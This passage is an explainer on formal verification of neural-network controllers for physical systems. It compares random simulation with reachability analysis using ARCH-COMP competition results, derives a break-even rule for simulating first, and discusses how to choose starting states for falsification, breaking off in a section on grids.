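# Random simulation before reachability analysis in the verification of learned controllers

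## What has to be shown about a learned controller, and what one run can show

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Researchers have trained such controllers to keep a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, balance pendulums, fly quadrotors and dock spacecraft. Before anyone relies on one, someone has to show that no permitted starting state leads to harm. Two kinds of computation help check this. A simulation computes what the system does from one starting state, while reachability analysis tries to enclose everything the system could do from all the permitted starting states.

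Some verification tools use both simulation and proof. On most problems, CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates runs from random starting states and attempts a proof only if none of them breaks the requirement. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues describe this in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), which gives the results of a yearly friendly competition among such tools. Whether simulating first makes sense depends on what a single run can show.

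### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled. Its state, x, is a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and the equation x' = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes while the controller applies the input u. At fixed intervals, the controller, a neural network, reads the state, computes one value of u and holds it until the next reading. By then the state has changed, partly because of u, so each output of the network affects the states it reads later. The controller and plant together form the closed loop.

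Checking the network by itself, known as open-loop verification, is a different task. CORA's *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of checking whether a network still classifies a noisy image correctly. That check runs the network once, whereas a closed loop runs it dozens of times, and a slightly poor output at one step changes the state at every later step.

In Sasaki and colleagues' version of adaptive cruise control, for example, a car with a network controller follows another car. The state is the position, speed and acceleration of each car, six numbers in all. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The following car starts between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2, and both accelerations start at zero. The initial set contains every combination of these values, so it is a six-dimensional box with zero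 width in the two acceleration dimensions. After the start, the lead car brakes. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives the desired speed, the desired time gap, the following car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and returns an acceleration command.

For 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, the distance between the cars must stay at or above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. At the start, the required distance is about 52 and the actual gap is at least 79, so every permitted start meets the requirement with room to spare. The open question is whether the controller later lets the gap fall below the required distance.

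Other requirements are about reaching a goal, such as getting a robot to a goal region in time. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines safety to cover both kinds of requirement. From every starting state, the system must reach the goal within the step limit and must not be in an unsafe state at any step.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that without the time limit in these definitions, no algorithm can decide in general whether a closed loop ever reaches a given set of states. The plant in the proof just returns the network's output as the new state. The network has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, and one pass through it carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose memory is a pair of whole numbers. Repeating the loop therefore runs a program,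 and an algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches its target could also decide whether any such program halts, which is provably impossible. The result holds even when the initial set contains a single state.

### One counterexample against infinitely many starts

A controller is safe if, from every starting state in the initial set, the system stays outside the unsafe region up to the time limit. One starting state that leads into the unsafe region within that time is a counterexample, and is enough to show that the controller is unsafe. If the model includes disturbances, such as a small unknown error in a vehicle's acceleration, a counterexample consists of a starting state and a disturbance that together lead the system into the unsafe region.

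In one of the competition's double-pendulum problems, two angles and two angular velocities must stay between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, and each of the four may start anywhere between 1.0 and 1.3. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tool CROWN-Reach needed only one simulation, starting with all four at 1.3, to refute the claim that the controller meets this requirement.

Successful runs alone cannot prove that a controller succeeds from every starting state in a box. A box with any width contains infinitely many starting states, and a thousand runs test only a thousand of them. They don't show what happens from the states in between, unless one also knows something about how fast the outcome can change from one start to the next. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, therefore deny that sampled simulations can ever support a statement such as "no trajectory from the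 initial set hits an obstacle".

A controller that behaves well at a thousand scattered starting states often behaves well near them too, but this is not guaranteed, because a neural network can change its behaviour abruptly. An example with two neurons is enough to show how.

### A small example

Take a plant whose state is one number, x, and which moves in steps:

next x = 1.5x + u

Left alone, with u at zero, x grows by half at each step. The controller is

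u = −ReLU(x) + 20 ReLU(x − 0.95)

where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of such networks. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(0.3) is 0.3 and ReLU(−0.3) is 0. The initial set is every x from 0 to 1, and the requirement is that x be at most 1.2 after one step.

For any start x up to 0.95, the second unit returns zero and the first contributes −x, so the next state is 1.5x − x = 0.5x. Someone who tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 sees the state halve every time and end no higher than 0.45, well below the limit.

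Above 0.95 the second unit switches on with a weight of 20, so the next state is 0.5x + 20(x − 0.95), or 20.5x − 19. This violates the requirement by exceeding 1.2 for every start above 20.2/20.5, or about 0.9854. A start of 0.98 still passes, with a next state of 1.09. Starts of 0.99 and 1 fail, with next states of 1.295 and 1.5.

The counterexamples fill a strip at the upper edge of the initial set, a little under 1.5 per cent of its width. One run from inside the strip is enough to refute the controller. Runs from anywhere else look excellent and give no sign of the strip, except for the few that start between 0.95 and 0.9854, where the next state already rises steeply with the starting state. Real controllers have hundreds of units instead of two, and nobody can tell from the weights where the units switch.

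### Reachable sets and three verdicts

Checking all starts requires computing with sets of states. The reachable set at a given time consists of every state the closed loop can be in at that time, from any start in the initial set and under any permitted disturbance. In the small example, the reachable set after one step runs from 0 to 1.5. A controller is safe exactly when none of its reachable sets overlaps the unsafe region.

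Exact reachable sets are available only in special cases (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026), so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe region, neither does the reachable set, and the controller is safe from every start.

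If the computed reachable set touches the unsafe region, the result is usually inconclusive, because the overlap may contain states the system can really reach or only states added by over-approximation. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) therefore use the term "one-sided guarantees" in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*.

An over-approximation can prove a system unsafe in one case, when it lies wholly inside the unsafe region at some time. The over-approximation contains every state the system can be in at that time, so every starting state leads to an unsafe one. This seldom happens for a whole initial set, but it can easily happen for a small part of one or for a single starting state.

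The small example shows each outcome. A crude way to over-approximate the next state is to find the range of each of the three terms, 1.5x, −ReLU(x) and 20 ReLU(x − 0.95), and to add up the ranges as if the terms had nothing to do with one another. For four choices of starting states this gives:

| Starting states | True next states | Over-approximation | Verdict on "at most 1.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
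| 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.375 | −0.75 to 1.125 | proved |
| 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.45 | −0.9 to 1.35 | unknown |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 2.5 | unknown |
| 0.99 to 1 | 1.295 to 1.5 | 1.285 to 1.51 | falsified |

The two middle rows get the same verdict, although the controller is safe from every start in the upper row and unsafe from some starts in the lower row.

Published results use these three verdicts under varying names. "Proved" means that the requirement holds from every start in the initial set, "falsified" means that a counterexample exists, and "unknown" means that the method established neither. An "unknown" result depends on the method as well as the controller. JuliaReach, one of the four tools that took part in the competition in 2026, returned "unknown" on the quadrotor problem after about 10 seconds, while CORA proved the same requirement in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in just under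 an hour, according to Sasaki and colleagues. On the spacecraft-docking problem, CORA's simulated runs seemed stable, but its over-approximation grew far too large, and no tool proved or falsified the requirement.

Simulated runs often stay safe even when the analysis cannot prove safety. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) reports 400 simulated runs of a small system, none of which enters the unsafe region. The over-approximation of the reachable set also avoids that region up to time 5, which proves the system safe for that period. Up to time 10 it overlaps the region, so the verdict for the longer period is "uncertain". This verdict is right because the runs make safety more believable but cannot show whether the overlap contains only unreachable states or also a small set of reachable ones.

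To prove that a controller reaches a goal, the over-approximation must lie inside the goal, and to refute it, the over-approximation must miss the goal at every permitted time. The test that Akinwande and colleagues use requires the whole set to be inside the goal at a single step, but their definition allows runs from different starting states to reach the goal at different steps. A controller whose runs pass through the goal at different times, and are never all inside it at once, could therefore meet the requirement but fail the test, even if the reachable sets were exact.

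All of this assumes that the computed set contains the reachable set. A method is sound if its "proved" and "falsified" verdicts are never wrong about the model. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. It is also easy to lose. Wang and colleagues compared seven tools in 2023 and found that, on a quadrotor problem, the sets from the version of CORA they ran did not cover the simulated runs. A set that leaves out states the system visits is not an over-approximation, and a proof based on it would be worthless. Ordinary simulation is not sound either. Computers round numbers and advance time in small steps, so a run that only just breaks the requirement may be a numerical artefact.

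### The model and the machine

Every verdict concerns the model, which consists of the equations, timing, initial set and disturbances as written down. Small changes to these can reverse the verdict. The competition's single-pendulum problem requires the pendulum's angle to lie between 0 and 1 from half a second to one second after the start. Three tools proved this for a network that reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as responding continuously, and for that model Sasaki and colleagues show a run from a corner of the initial set that violates the requirement. The requirement also failed when Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with straight-line steps of 0.05 seconds. These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they concern three different models of the same pendulum.

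A model can differ more than this from the real machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a small racing car through corridors using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. They verified on a model that the car would keep 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, then tested the verified controllers on the real car. Roughly 90 per cent of the runs were safe when all reflective surfaces were covered, but there were more crashes when they were uncovered. The proofs were correct for the model, which assumed that every beam returned the true distance to a wall. In the building, some beams bounced off shiny surfaces, and the readings showed gaps where there was wall.

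A safety proof carries over from the model to the real system if, at every time step and for every possible test case, the model's reachable set contains that of the real system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this property, reachset conformance, as necessary and sufficient for the transfer. It helps only with proofs, because a model that contains everything the machine does will normally also contain things the machine never does, so a counterexample in the model may have no counterpart in reality. Engineers can check conformance only against the finite set of measurements they have. One measurement outside the model's reachable set can refute conformance, but measurements can't prove it, because it must hold for every possible test case.

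## The order of work, and when simulating first saves time

Simulation can only refute a requirement, while reachability analysis mostly proves one. Simulation usually goes first because it takes less computation, but whether this saves time, and how much, depends on the problem.

### The procedure in five steps

For a safety requirement, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw starting states at random from the initial set. If the model includes disturbances, draw those at random too.
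2. Simulate the closed loop from each starting state up to the time limit.
3. Check each run against the requirement. If a run violates it, go to step 4. If no run does, go to step 5.
4. Recompute the violating run with sets, so that the result encloses the true trajectory despite numerical error. If the enclosure lies wholly inside the unsafe region at some time, stop with the verdict "falsified". Otherwise try the next violating run, and go to step 5 when none is left.
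5. Run reachability analysis on the whole initial set. If the over-approximation never touches the unsafe region, stop with the verdict "proved". Otherwise stop with "unknown", or split the initial set into smaller cells and analyse each of them.

Step 3 alone is not enough for a verdict. If step 4 fails to confirm a violation and step 5 then succeeds, the verdict is "proved", and the simulated violation must have been a numerical artefact. Step 5 can also give the verdict "falsified", usually because the over-approximation for one small cell lies wholly inside the unsafe region.

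Every verdict comes from a set computation, so a poor simulator cannot cause a wrong verdict. It may only waste time by missing violations or producing spurious ones. Step 2 can therefore use a fast, ordinary solver. According to the CORA *Manual*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, the toolbox uses ode45, a standard MATLAB routine that gives no guaranteed bound on its error.

### How the tools differ

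CORA has simulated first since it entered the competition in 2022, but that year it left out step 4. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) lists the time CORA spent on each stage of each problem. On a problem about steering an airplane, CORA spent 1.46 seconds computing random runs and 0.003 seconds checking them, then returned "violated". JuliaReach's developers warned in the same report that simulations without validation may give wrong results.

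The confirming step appeared a year later in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023), which describes the full order. Random runs come first, followed by a set-based check of any violating run or, if there is none, an attempt at a proof. The description is almost the same in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), and Sasaki and colleagues (2026) still give the same reason for the check, that "simulations are not sound".

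Confirming a violation can take longer than finding it. On the single pendulum in 2023, CORA needed 0.50 seconds for the random runs and 2.10 seconds to confirm a violation. On one of the double-pendulum problems, the times were 0.62 and 5.59 seconds. The 2023 results show no confirmation time for the violations in VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. That problem moves in discrete steps, so there is no differential equation to integrate and only rounding could make the simulation wrong.

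This order was meant to save computer time, and the 2023 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues presents it as a step towards push-button verification. Until then, the people entering a tool usually tuned its settings by hand and wrote known counterexamples into the code, which took time and expert knowledge. Running random simulation first lets CORA search for a counterexample without anyone specifying where one lies.

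CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also contains a falsifier that samples starting states. The rest of the tool bounds the network's output, encloses the plant's motion, and splits the initial set where the bounds are too loose. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the tool's refutations to simulated runs. They do not mention a set-based confirmation or say whether the falsifier always runs before the proof attempt.

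JuliaReach's developers choose one starting point, often the one with the highest value in every dimension, instead of drawing a random batch. The tool then immediately encloses the run from that point in sets. This merges steps 2 to 4, because a violation that the enclosure establishes needs no further confirmation. The method is fast when the guess is good, but otherwise the developers must guess again, and the competition times do not include the time spent guessing.

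Other entrants have refuted requirements with reachability analysis alone by applying it to a small part of the initial set, though a person again had to know roughly which part to choose. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, did this in 2023 and took about 45 seconds on each of the two double-pendulum problems, compared with 3 and 6 seconds for CORA and 1 and 5 seconds for JuliaReach.

### The 2026 competition and its times

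In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems, the same ones as the year before, though not every tool attempted every problem. Several problems come in more than one version. All tools ran on one server with a 64-core processor, each in its own Docker image. The organisers introduced the shared hardware in 2023. In 2022, each team used its own machine, so times from that year are hard to compare across tools. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and fewer than about a thousand neurons.

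The organisers say they do not intend to rank the tools. Differences in time partly reflect the programming language, and the teams adjusted settings to each problem. CORA's developers, for instance, tuned the parameters for all benchmarks to balance precision against time.

The table lists the verdicts and times, in seconds, that Sasaki and colleagues report for some of the problems. It omits immrax, which analyses a different model of each problem.

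| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.5 |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | proved, 4.1 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU network | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 66 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 7.6 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | not proved |
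| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 |
| VerticalCAS, descending at 22.5 ft/s | proved, 0.13 | proved, 0.39 | proved, 0.001 |
| VerticalCAS, descending at 25.5 ft/s | falsified, 0.07 | falsified, 0.03 | falsified, under 0.001 |

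The quadrotor entry for JuliaReach has no time because the 9.5 seconds listed for it appear to belong to a proof for a much smaller initial set.

The two double-pendulum rows are weak evidence for simulating first, because they concern different controllers with different requirements. JuliaReach refuted one requirement in 0.4 seconds and took 825 seconds to prove the other. The "more robust" controller had to keep the state between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds and failed, while the "less robust" one had to keep it between −1.7 and 2 for a full second and succeeded. For the refutation, JuliaReach followed a single starting point at low precision, whereas for the proof it split the initial set into 72 boxes and analysed each at much higher precision. CORA's times for the same two problems are almost equal, at 5.59 seconds for "falsified" and 5.60 for "unknown".

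The airplane is an easy case for any method that samples starting states. Its sideways position and three angles must stay between −1 and 1 for two seconds, but each angle may start anywhere from 0 to 1, so some permitted starts are already on the edge of the unsafe region.

The two VerticalCAS rows use the same networks and requirement, and differ only in how fast the aircraft is descending at the start. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft after each of ten one-second steps, and the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration. Every tool finds the right verdict in a fraction of a second, whether or not the requirement holds, so simulating first can save hardly any time.

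Results from different years give two closer comparisons. In 2023, the competition required the "less robust" double-pendulum controller to stay between −1.0 and 1.7, with the same initial set and time limit as in 2026. JuliaReach refuted this requirement in about 5 seconds, but took 825 seconds to prove the looser one in 2026. The single-pendulum requirement was the same in both years, but the initial angle could be as large as 1.2 in 2023, and JuliaReach found a violation in 0.5 seconds. With the maximum lowered to 1.175 in 2026, it proved the requirement in 4.1 seconds. Proving therefore took more than 150 times as long as refuting on the double pendulum and about 8 times as long on the single pendulum, although the tool changed between the two years.

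The time saved by simulating first depends on how long reachability analysis would have spent on a false requirement. Even these pairs do not measure that, because they compare refuting a false requirement with proving a true one. Measuring it would require running a tool on the same problems with the simulation step switched off, and Sasaki and colleagues report no such run.

### The break-even rule

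Even without a measured saving, one can work out when simulating first should save time. Let c be the time in seconds to simulate and check the whole batch, v the time to confirm a violation, and R the time for reachability analysis. Let q be the probability that the batch contains a violation, and suppose for simplicity that confirmation always succeeds.

Someone who goes straight to reachability analysis always pays R. Someone who simulates first always pays c, and then pays v with chance q or R with chance 1 − q. The expected cost of simulating first is therefore

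c + qv + (1 − q)R

This is smaller than R exactly when

c < q(R − v)

The left side is the time the batch takes on every run, and the right side is the average time it saves, since each violation found replaces an analysis taking time R with a confirmation taking time v.

JuliaReach's double-pendulum times give v = 0.4 and R = 825. If we assume that a batch takes 1 second, the break-even value of q is 1/(825 − 0.4), or about 0.12 per cent. Simulating first then saves time on average if it finds a violation in more than about one problem in 825.

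The threshold depends on the tool as much as on the problem, and faster proofs make the simulations harder to justify by raising it. CROWN-Reach completes the same proof in 67 seconds instead of 825, so the threshold rises to about 1.5 per cent. JuliaReach needed 40 minutes in 2025, before its developers rewrote part of the code, and the threshold would then have been 0.04 per cent.

The chance q is the probability that the requirement is false multiplied by the probability that, if it is false, the batch contains a counterexample. It differs from the hit probability, which concerns a single randomly drawn start. If one controller in ten is faulty and a batch exposes half of the faulty ones, q is 5 per cent. An early version of a controller, which may well be faulty, therefore justifies more simulation than one that has already passed many tests.

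The report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gives CORA's 2023 simulation and reachability analysis times separately, which provides measured values of c and R for the same calculation. The last column below is c/R, the break-even q if confirmation took no time.

| Problem (CORA, 2023) | Simulation, s | Reachability analysis, s | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 5.11 | 352.84 | 1.4% |
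| Cart on a spring, ReLU network | 3.05 | 21.94 | 14% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1.63 | 4.05 | 40% |
| Unicycle model of a car | 5.73 | 6.97 | 82% |
| VerticalCAS, descending at 19.5 ft/s | 0.18 | 0.19 | 95% |

For the quadrotor, simulating first adds little time when a requirement is true and can save much more when it is false. For VerticalCAS, it nearly doubles the time on every true requirement and saves time overall only if almost every requirement is false. The time needed to confirm violations raises the thresholds further, most of all where R is small. If confirming a violation in the cruise-control problem took 2 seconds, about as long as on the single pendulum, the threshold would be 80 per cent instead of 40. Once v reaches R, simulating first cannot save time at any value of q.

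The threshold for the quadrotor has risen sharply. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that in 2022, on the developers' own machine, CORA spent 0.86 seconds on its simulations and 3,941 seconds on the reachable set. Those times put the threshold near 0.02 per cent. By 2026, the whole job took 33 seconds on the shared server. If simulation still took about 5 of those seconds, the threshold is now around 18 per cent.

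These figures understate R because they count only computer time. A proof often needs someone to choose the precision, the time step and the number of cells, and they may spend hours on a requirement that is false. Adding one hour of this work to R in the cruise-control row, with human and computer time weighted equally, lowers the threshold from 40 per cent to less than 0.05 per cent. The case for simulating first is therefore much stronger on a new problem that nobody has tuned a tool for than it appears from the competition times.

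A user with spare processor cores can also start the simulations and the reachability analysis together, and stop the analysis if a simulation finds a violation. The simulations still use computing power, but they add little or no waiting time.

### Reachability analysis on a false requirement

R in the rule should be the time reachability analysis takes on problems where the batch would find a violation, and on those problems the requirement is false. If the batch finds no violation, the user has to run the analysis anyway, so its time cancels out. The 825 seconds in the example and every R in the table above come from true requirements, so the thresholds are reliable only if the analysis takes about as long on false ones.

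On a false requirement, reachability analysis often ends in "unknown", and the two-neuron controller from the previous section shows why. Its true next states run from 0 to 1.5, and the limit is 1.2. Any sound over-approximation must contain 1.5, so it cannot prove the requirement, but it must also contain the safe state 0, so it cannot lie wholly in the unsafe region. As long as the analysis treats the initial set as one piece, it can only return "unknown", no matter how precise it is or how long it runs.

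Splitting can help because a small enough cell may contain only counterexamples. Suppose the analysis repeatedly halves the initial set, which runs from 0 to 1, and always keeps the upper half. After seven halvings, the cell runs from about 0.992 to 1, and even the crude over-approximation of its next states, about 1.33 to 1.51, lies entirely above 1.2. This gives a sound refutation after eight set computations. Real problems have more dimensions and no indication of which half to keep. Splitting a four-dimensional initial set this finely in every dimension gives 128 to the fourth power, or about 268 million cells.

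An inner approximation, a set guaranteed to lie inside the reachable set, can also refute a requirement. If any part of it is unsafe, some permitted start leads to an unsafe state. According to Althoff and colleagues, CORA can compute such sets for some kinds of system, but only at single points in time, not for the intervals between them.

The time needed to analyze a false requirement depends on what the tool does when the analysis first reaches the unsafe region. A tool that splits cells and tries again can take longer on a false requirement than on a true one, because cells containing both safe starts and counterexamples never pass, however small they become. In that case, the thresholds above are too high and understate the value of simulating first.

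A tool that stops at the first failure can be much quicker. Althoff and colleagues explain that CORA's reachability analysis ends as soon as it detects a violation of the specified requirement. Because CORA checks an over-approximation, it can detect a violation before any real trajectory breaks the requirement, and it must detect one by the time a real trajectory does.

In the 2026 competition, the run that JuliaReach enclosed for the airplane broke the requirement within the first 7 of 20 control periods. An over-approximation for the whole initial set contains that run, so an analysis with early stopping could skip at least the last 13 periods. For the "more robust" double pendulum, the violation came within the first 18 of 20 periods, so early stopping is guaranteed to skip only the last two. Early stopping may also explain why CORA took no longer to return "unknown" on one double pendulum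 than "falsified" on the other, but Sasaki and colleagues do not break down its times.

Stopping early matters even more when a tool analyses many cells in turn. JuliaReach took 825 seconds for 72 boxes, or about 11.5 seconds per box. If the requirement had been false and the first box had contained a counterexample, an analysis that stopped there would have taken about 11.5 seconds instead of 825. With c = 1 and v = 0.4 as before, the break-even q would rise from 0.12 per cent to about 9 per cent.

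The confirmed run gives the verdict "falsified" and a starting state that an engineer can examine, whereas the stopped analysis usually gives "unknown" and a box that may or may not contain a counterexample. The user would still have to simulate runs from inside the box or split it further to find out, and R should include the time this takes.

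## Choosing the starting states and the number of runs

The break-even rule depends on q, the chance that a batch contains a violation. When a controller is faulty, q depends on the number of runs in the batch and their starting states.

### The run-count formula

Let p be the hit probability, the chance that one randomly drawn starting state is a counterexample. A single run misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N runs miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the batch contains at least one counterexample with probability

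1 − (1 − p)^N

To reach a chosen chance of success s, the batch needs

N ≥ ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, getting a 95 per cent chance of a hit takes roughly 3/p runs, and getting a 99 per cent chance takes roughly 4.6/p.

In the two-neuron example, the counterexamples fill about 1.46 per cent of the initial set, so the probability p that a uniformly drawn starting state is a counterexample is about 0.0146. A hundred runs find none about 23 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one takes 204 runs, and a 99 per cent chance takes 313.

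The hit probability p depends on how one draws the starting states as well as on the controller. In the same example, drawing them only from 0.9 to 1 would raise p to 14.6 per cent and reduce the number of runs needed from 204 to 19. Nobody knows p beforehand, so engineers have to choose the smallest p they want to be reasonably sure of catching and use the formula to calculate N from it.

### The effect of dimension

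Suppose violations occur only when every variable starts in the top tenth of its range. With one variable, these starting states make up a tenth of the initial set, and each additional variable divides their share by ten.

| Dimensions | Hit probability | Uniform runs for a 95% chance | Corners of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 | 2 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 16 |
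| 6 | 0.0001% | about 3 million | 64 |

One run from the right corner finds the violation at once in every row.

The table may understate how many runs uniform draws need. If the outcome depends roughly linearly on the starting state, the counterexamples fill a corner sliced off by a flat cut rather than a small box. If the cut meets each edge a tenth of the way along, the sliced-off corner has only 1/24 of the small box's volume in four dimensions and 1/720 in six. A 95 per cent chance of finding a counterexample then takes about 720,000 runs in four dimensions and over 2 billion in six.

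The probability p depends on how many variables must take unusual values together, which can be far fewer than the number of state variables. If a violation needs only one variable to be in its top tenth, p is 10 per cent however many others there are. Variables with a fixed starting value don't count either. In the cruise-control problem, the two accelerations are fixed, which leaves four dimensions and 16 corners. In each version of VerticalCAS, only the relative altitude varies at the start, over a range of 4 feet. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach used random simulation to refute every false version it tried.

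### Corner starts in the competition

On two problems with more dimensions, the "more robust" double pendulum and the airplane, JuliaReach found a violation from a single starting state, the upper corner, where every variable has its highest value.

The pendulum's upper corner is a good guess because it gives the controller the least time to react. All four values must stay at or below 1.5. From the upper corner, an angle of 1.3 growing at a constant 1.3 per second would reach the limit in about 0.15 seconds. From the lower corner, an angle of 1.0 growing at a constant 1.0 per second would take 0.5 seconds, and the requirement covers only 0.4 seconds. These estimates ignore gravity and the controller.

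The airplane's three velocities and three angles can each start anywhere from 0 to 1, while its other state variables start at fixed values. JuliaReach found a violation in the sideways position, which starts at 0 and must not exceed 1. The equations of motion give an initial sideways speed of about 1.27 when all six varying values start at 1, but only about 0.54 when they start at 0.5, the middle of the set. At a speed of 1.27, the airplane would reach the limit after 0.79 seconds, and the violation came within 0.7 seconds.

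Neither case shows how rare the counterexamples are. CORA's random runs also found violations on both problems. Uniform draws may work well there too, or CORA may have drawn some of its starting states from corners.

### Why extreme starts often work

A corner of the starting set is a worst starting state when raising each variable's starting value either always brings the system closer to the unsafe region or always moves it farther away. If raising any of the values brings the system closer, no start can be worse than the one with every value at its maximum. If raising some values brings it closer and raising others moves it farther away, the worst start is the corner with the first group at their maximums and the second at their minimums.

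If the outcome is linear in the starting state, a worst start always lies at a corner of the initial box. Many nonlinear systems are close to linear over a short time and a narrow initial set, so their worst start is often at or near a corner. One run from the centre, plus one for each variable with only that variable changed, is enough to estimate whether increasing each variable makes the outcome better or worse. That takes five runs in four dimensions, compared with 16 to try every corner.

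Choosing the highest value in every dimension is only a rule of thumb, and it can miss the most dangerous corner. In the cruise-control problem, that corner has the lead car as far back and as slow as permitted and the following car as far forward and as fast as permitted, which leaves a gap of 79. Taking the highest value in every dimension puts the lead car 20 units further ahead, which widens the gap to 99 and makes the test much easier to pass.

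Experiments with other kinds of system also favour extreme values. Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, describe an earlier evaluation of SNOBFIT, an optimisation program that builds an approximate model of the outcome. Given only the pass or fail result of each run, SNOBFIT tended to move towards the extremes of the permitted ranges. It still performed at least as well as Nelder–Mead, a classic search method, which was also given a measure of how close each run came to failing.

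This led Ramezani and colleagues to propose Hybrid-Corner-Random, which mixes random values with extreme ones and does no optimisation. They describe its results on published benchmarks as surprisingly good and suggest it as a baseline for more sophisticated methods. Their line-search method, which adapts to earlier results, did better. Those benchmarks mostly vary input signals during a run, such as a car's throttle, so they give only indirect evidence about how to choose starting states.

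### Counterexamples away from the corners

A learned controller can fail in the middle of the initial set while working perfectly at its edges. Two more neurons are enough to change the earlier example in this way. Keep the same plant, initial set and limit of 1.2, but let the controller be

u = −ReLU(x) + 20 ReLU(x − 0.6) − 40 ReLU(x − 0.65) + 20 ReLU(x − 0.7)

Below 0.6 and above 0.7, the last three terms cancel or are zero, and the next state is 0.5x. Between those points they add a narrow spike that peaks at 0.65, where the next state is 1.325. Every start between about 0.644 and 0.656 violates the requirement. The two ends of the initial set give next states of 0 and 0.5, so testing them finds no violation. Testing 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 doesn't find one either. A hundred uniform random draws find at least one violation about 72 per cent of the time.

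*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition that rules out such cases. Its method estimates a reachable set by simulating from sampled starting states and enclosing the results in a slightly enlarged convex shape. Sampling only the boundary of the initial set is enough if every point on the boundary of the reachable set comes from a starting state on the boundary of the initial set. The spike breaks this condition because the largest next state comes from the interior of the initial set.

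Where the condition holds, it helps to draw more starting states from the boundary. Lew and colleagues tested this on a disc that a simple linear map stretches in one direction. With 1,000 samples each time, their estimates became more accurate as they shifted the draws from the whole disc towards its edge. However, a boundary includes much more than its corners, and a four-dimensional box has eight three-dimensional faces, so sampling only the boundary removes just one dimension from the search.

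The airplane's worst start, measured by initial sideways speed, is also not a corner, but the difference is smaller. With all three velocities at 1, the speed is greatest, at 1.73, when the roll angle is 0, the pitch is about 0.79 and the yaw is about 0.96. The corner JuliaReach used gives 1.27, but the corner with roll at 0 and the other two angles at 1 gives 1.70. Testing all the corners would therefore come very close to the maximum.

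Intermediate values are essential for some requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's falsification category, in which tools look only for violations. The developers of one tool, ATheNA, studied each model and wrote down hints about which inputs would break each requirement. Some hints point to extremes, such as starting an F-16 with the highest permitted roll and the lowest permitted pitch to break the requirement that it must not hit the ground. This combination differs from setting every starting value to its maximum.

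Other hints suggest values in the middle of the range. One requirement for an automatic transmission is that if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first 4 seconds. Full throttle pushes the engine past 3,000, so the condition fails and the requirement holds automatically. With no throttle, the car stays below 35, so the requirement also holds. The hint is an average throttle of about 45 per cent, which is enough to take the car past 35 while keeping the engine below 3,000. Tests at the extremes alone would probably miss this violation.

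### Grids, evenly spread points and mixtures

A grid places starts at regular intervals. With ten cells per side and one start at the centre of each cell, it needs 10,000 runs in four dimensions and a million in six. In the corner-tenth example, the grid is certain to hit the counterexamples, whereas three times as many runs from uniformly random starts have a 95 per cent chance of hitting them at least once.

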